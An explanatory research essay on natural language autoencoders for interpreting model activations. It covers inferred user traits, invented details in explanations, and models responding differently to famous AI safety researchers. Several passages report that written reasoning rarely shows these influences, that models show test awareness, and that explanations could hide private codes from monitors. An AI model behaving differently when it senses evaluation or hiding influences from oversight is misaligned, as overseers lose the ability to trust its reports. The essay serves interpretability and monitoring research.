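$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\big]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

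An NLA can score in that range and still make many mistakes about the user. If a user's native language accounts for 0.5% of the variance, omitting it would lower an NLA's score only from 0.700 to 0.695, so training only weakly penalises the verbaliser for getting it wrong.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. For the summaries, they asked Claude what a language model must be "thinking about" as it read a passage. The verbaliser therefore started out imitating one model's guesses about another, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

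### English messages answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. One message that got a Russian reply mentions vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The NLA explanations already refer to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and they describe the user as a non-native speaker whose first language is "really" Russian.

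The replacement shows that the word was unnecessary, but the message could still have contained other cues. The model may have responded to phrasing that sounded translated, which could run through the whole message and would remain after the drink was changed.

The team then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of each language in the explanations. The language of the reply appeared well before the reply began and kept appearing. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not just naming languages at random.

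Because the guesses came so early and were so persistent, the team suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They found data that matched. On such examples, the model can predict the response's language only by working out which language the prompt was translated from, so training would reward it for guessing the user's "real" language and replying in it. A user who simply wrote in English may then get a reply they can't read.

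This is one of the best cases of an implied attribute in a large commercial model, because the guess is visible in the model's reply without a prompt for an infobox. The evidence that the representation of Russian causes the reply is still indirect. The model switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show how often explanations mention a foreign language when the model then answers in English.

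An early mention of Russian could also reflect a plan to write in Russian rather than a belief about the user. The same team used an NLA on a rhyming couplet and found "rabbit" in the explanations at the end of the first line, a line before Opus 4.6 wrote the word. Counting mentions of "Russian" can't distinguish such a plan from a belief about the user's native language, although the wording about the user's first language favours a belief.

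The couplet experiment also provides a way to test this. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z).$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and the intended change succeeded about half the time. The evidence in the language-switching case came instead from the champagne test and the training data. Changing "native Russian speaker" to "native English speaker" in the explanations would show whether the reply returns to English. Asking the steered model an indirect question, such as which keyboard layout the user probably has, would help distinguish a belief about the user from a plan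 to write in Russian.

### Tests on gender, native language and age

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five quantitative tests of what NLA explanations reveal, including user traits such as gender or occupation. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored higher as training progressed, though sometimes only slightly. But the researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but not for showing that an explanation reveals anything a reader of the conversation would miss.

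Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose attributes that Alibaba's Qwen3 8B reports badly when asked. They used 849 English essays by writers with nine first languages and 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, and removed any text that stated or directly implied the attribute. They asked Qwen for the attribute in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few activations from the text. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it had the descriptions.

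So an elicited belief can understate what a model's activations contain. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, though, because the verbaliser had training that Qwen did not. It first learned from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on a writer's background. Qwen also received eight descriptions of each activation. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen with the same training that describes the text instead of the activations. Another limitation is that the writers are essayists and bloggers, not people chatting with an assistant.

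Results for age differed from those for native language. Age scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped. They suggest that Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. That seems plausible, since Claude Opus 4.8 was also much worse at inferring age than native language when it read the texts directly, and language models did poorly on age for real ChatGPT and PRISM users.

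There is less evidence that NLA explanations help predict what a model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, in which NLAs and several other methods did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If the change is to a user attribute, this means predicting whether the model uses that attribute.

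### Invented details

NLA explanations often include false statements about the text. In one example from Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check the claims in explanations of ordinary text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and false claims were usually related to the text. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to repeated claims.

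The guess "Russian" does well by both standards, but these standards are less reliable for user attributes in general. If the user never states their native language, we can't check a guess against the conversation as we could check a quotation. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems because neighbouring activations share much of their content. If the verbaliser associates kimchi with Koreans, it may output "Korean user" at every token where the model still represents kimchi. An explanation can also get the theme right but an important detail wrong, such as naming the right region but the wrong country.

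*Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot with 30 prompts, half in Spanish and half in English. Ten contained something unmistakably Colombian, ten contained one subtle cue, and ten were neutral. At the end of the prompt, the verbaliser's explanations mentioned a nationality for seven of nine prompts with a subtle cue and for two of ten neutral ones. Only one of those nine explanations named Colombia. Across the data, the verbaliser substituted countries such as Spain, Turkey and Canada.

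The paper concludes that the model comes to represent Colombian identity from a single cue, citing a p-value of 0.023, but that value comes from counting every nationality. For Colombia alone, the comparison is one in nine against none in ten, which is no evidence of a difference. Three quarters of the way through the prompt, explanations named a nationality slightly more often for neutral prompts than for prompts with a cue.

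Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Turkish" for Colombian users, the reconstructor could learn to turn "Turkish" into the right activation, and the loss would be low even though every one of those explanations was wrong.

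*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found private codes of this sort in a synthetic setting where the researchers knew the true content of each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the NLAs don't seem to hide much information in word choice or order. However, a code made of false claims would pass all of these tests, because a claim such as "the user is Turkish" keeps its meaning in French. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is better evidence against such a code, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

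Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy at the end of training, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. But the language model that assigned the reward compared each claim with the text and had instructions to ignore anything it couldn't check, including the author's intent and the model's inner state. A guess about an unstated native language would often be uncheckable, so this training may do little to correct it.

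### Users whom the model recognises

Nearly all the attributes discussed so far are shared by groups of people, and the model infers them about someone it has never encountered. But some users are well known enough to appear in the training data, and their names can let the model retrieve facts about them stored in its weights, including facts that never come up in the conversation.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce studied this in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), mainly using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which puts the user's account e-mail address into the model's context. They supplied an e-mail address and a memory file containing the user's name and professional background, so the model didn't have to infer who the user was from their writing.

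The 280 identities formed four groups of 70:

- famous people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the famous AI figures
- famous people outside AI, such as actors and athletes
- invented members of the general US population, who served as the baseline

Each identity received the same 100 or so items for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

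| Task | What the model did | Average shift for famous AI people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its behaviour | Chose an action in a dilemma, then gave its confidence that it would really act that way | -1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its ability | Estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question | -1.5 percentage points |
| Grading | Scored an assistant's reply from 1 to 10 | -0.11 points |
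| Borderline requests | Responded to requests that might be harmful | Similar refusal rate |

The averages are statistically significant but small. A few people produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in the predicted action fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. The model also used written reasoning in 25 percentage points more of those trials. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places in a ranking by overall shift, and eight of the top ten. (These shifts describe a model's response to a name and are no evidence about the person.)

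The results for borderline requests are noisier. Sonnet 5 was suspicious of Askell 7.3 points less often than of ordinary users, and of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. Askell's figure is the average of two conditions. The rate fell by 11 points with an address she has published and by 3.3 points with one that the researchers made up. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points in each condition, so some of the difference between the two addresses may be chance.

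Zhong and colleagues also chose the models and tasks partly because a pilot had shown effects with them. They dropped several tasks that showed no effect, most of which had clearer right answers. The averages therefore probably overstate how much a famous name matters in general.

The direction of the effect extends beyond Claude. The researchers compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families, this time with a simple system prompt that named the user. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 models, significantly so in 16, and no model showed a significant shift the other way. The names that produce the largest shifts vary between models. In a full run on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the largest shift was for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and Askell ranked 45th.

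### What the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of unwanted behaviour. In the main Claude runs, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), according to a language model judge that agreed closely with human labels on this question. But trials with no reasoning count as not mentioning the user, and for Sonnet the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit a passing mention.

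Comparisons between models suggest that mentions of the user in reasoning have become less common over time. They appeared in 64% of traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5, but in under 3% from the newest GPT and Claude models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The shifts in confidence and grades did not decline in the same way.

A user's name could influence a model's answer without passing through the written reasoning, so a model whose reasoning never mentions the user may not be hiding anything. Zhong and colleagues tested this by switching reasoning off. The average drop in confidence for famous people in AI was still 80% to 83% as large, and the drop for Askell barely changed.

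The result differed when the researchers stated the relevant attribute, telling Sonnet 5 that an invented user tests Claude models for misaligned behaviour. This lowered the model's confidence by 3.82 points, but only by 1.70 with reasoning switched off. The model also mentioned the user much more often, in up to a quarter of responses for some identities. The stated job therefore seems to affect confidence largely through the written reasoning, while a recognised name mostly does not. If implied attributes generally behave like names, monitoring a model's reasoning will miss much of their influence. That generalisation is still a guess, since a famous name conveys far more information than a job description.

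The small Llama model in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* often got the user's age group wrong when asked, even though a probe could detect it. Nothing called for the newer Claude and GPT models to mention the user's identity, but their answers still changed with it.

### Testing whether recognition causes the shifts

Zhong and colleagues measured only behaviour. When they gave Sonnet 4.6 a famous person's name and background and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of these people. This shows that it can recognise them, but not that it did so while grading a reply.

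Famous people outside AI had almost no effect on the model's confidence, so fame alone doesn't explain the shifts. Employers explain part of them, because invented colleagues of the famous AI figures produced smaller shifts in the same direction. On GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift was for an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whom the model can't have recognised.

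Two other explanations give the person's identity little or no direct role. Names of safety researchers often occur near discussions of unreliable AI, so they could make cautious answers more likely by association. The names could also lead the model to represent the conversation as a test. The judge rarely found mentions of a test in the model's reasoning, but this doesn't rule it out. Anthropic reported in its announcement that NLA explanations indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

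Activation patching suits this problem well because the prompts for a famous researcher and the invented colleague can differ only in the name. A researcher could run GLM-5.2 with each name and copy the activations at the name's tokens from the colleague's run into the famous person's. If confidence rises to the colleague's level, the model depends on something it represents at the name. Copying in the other direction would test whether the activations at the famous name are enough to lower confidence. As a control, copying between two invented colleagues should have no effect.

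With about 100 items, Sonnet's average confidence for one identity had sampling noise of 0.45 points, so the difference between two identities has noise of about 0.64 points. An average shift of 1.4 points would be only about two standard deviations, so the choice of names matters. It would be sensible to start with the outliers, such as Yudkowsky on GLM-5.2, and to read the probabilities of the possible answers directly instead of sampling one answer per question.

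Researchers could subtract the colleague's activation from the famous person's and describe the difference to find out what the activations at the name contain. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that NLAs can describe activation differences to some extent. When given the difference between a model trained to hide a secret word and the original model, the NLAs recovered the word for most of the models tested. For a famous user, the description might mention the person's work, AI safety in general or an evaluation. The verbaliser could also invent any of these, so its description would only be a hypothesis.

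An intervention could then separate the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a direction for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, computed from a prompt that announces a test and a matched prompt that does not. Researchers could compute a similar direction in GLM-5.2 and set the activations along it to their values in the colleague's run, leaving the famous name in place. If the model can still recall the person's work but its confidence returns to normal, the name probably lowers confidence by suggesting a test. If confidence stays low, they could repeat the procedure with a direction for "works on AI safety", computed from invented users who state that job. If confidence is still low after both interventions, that would suggest a cause more specific to the person, provided the interventions removed the information and not just one copy of it.
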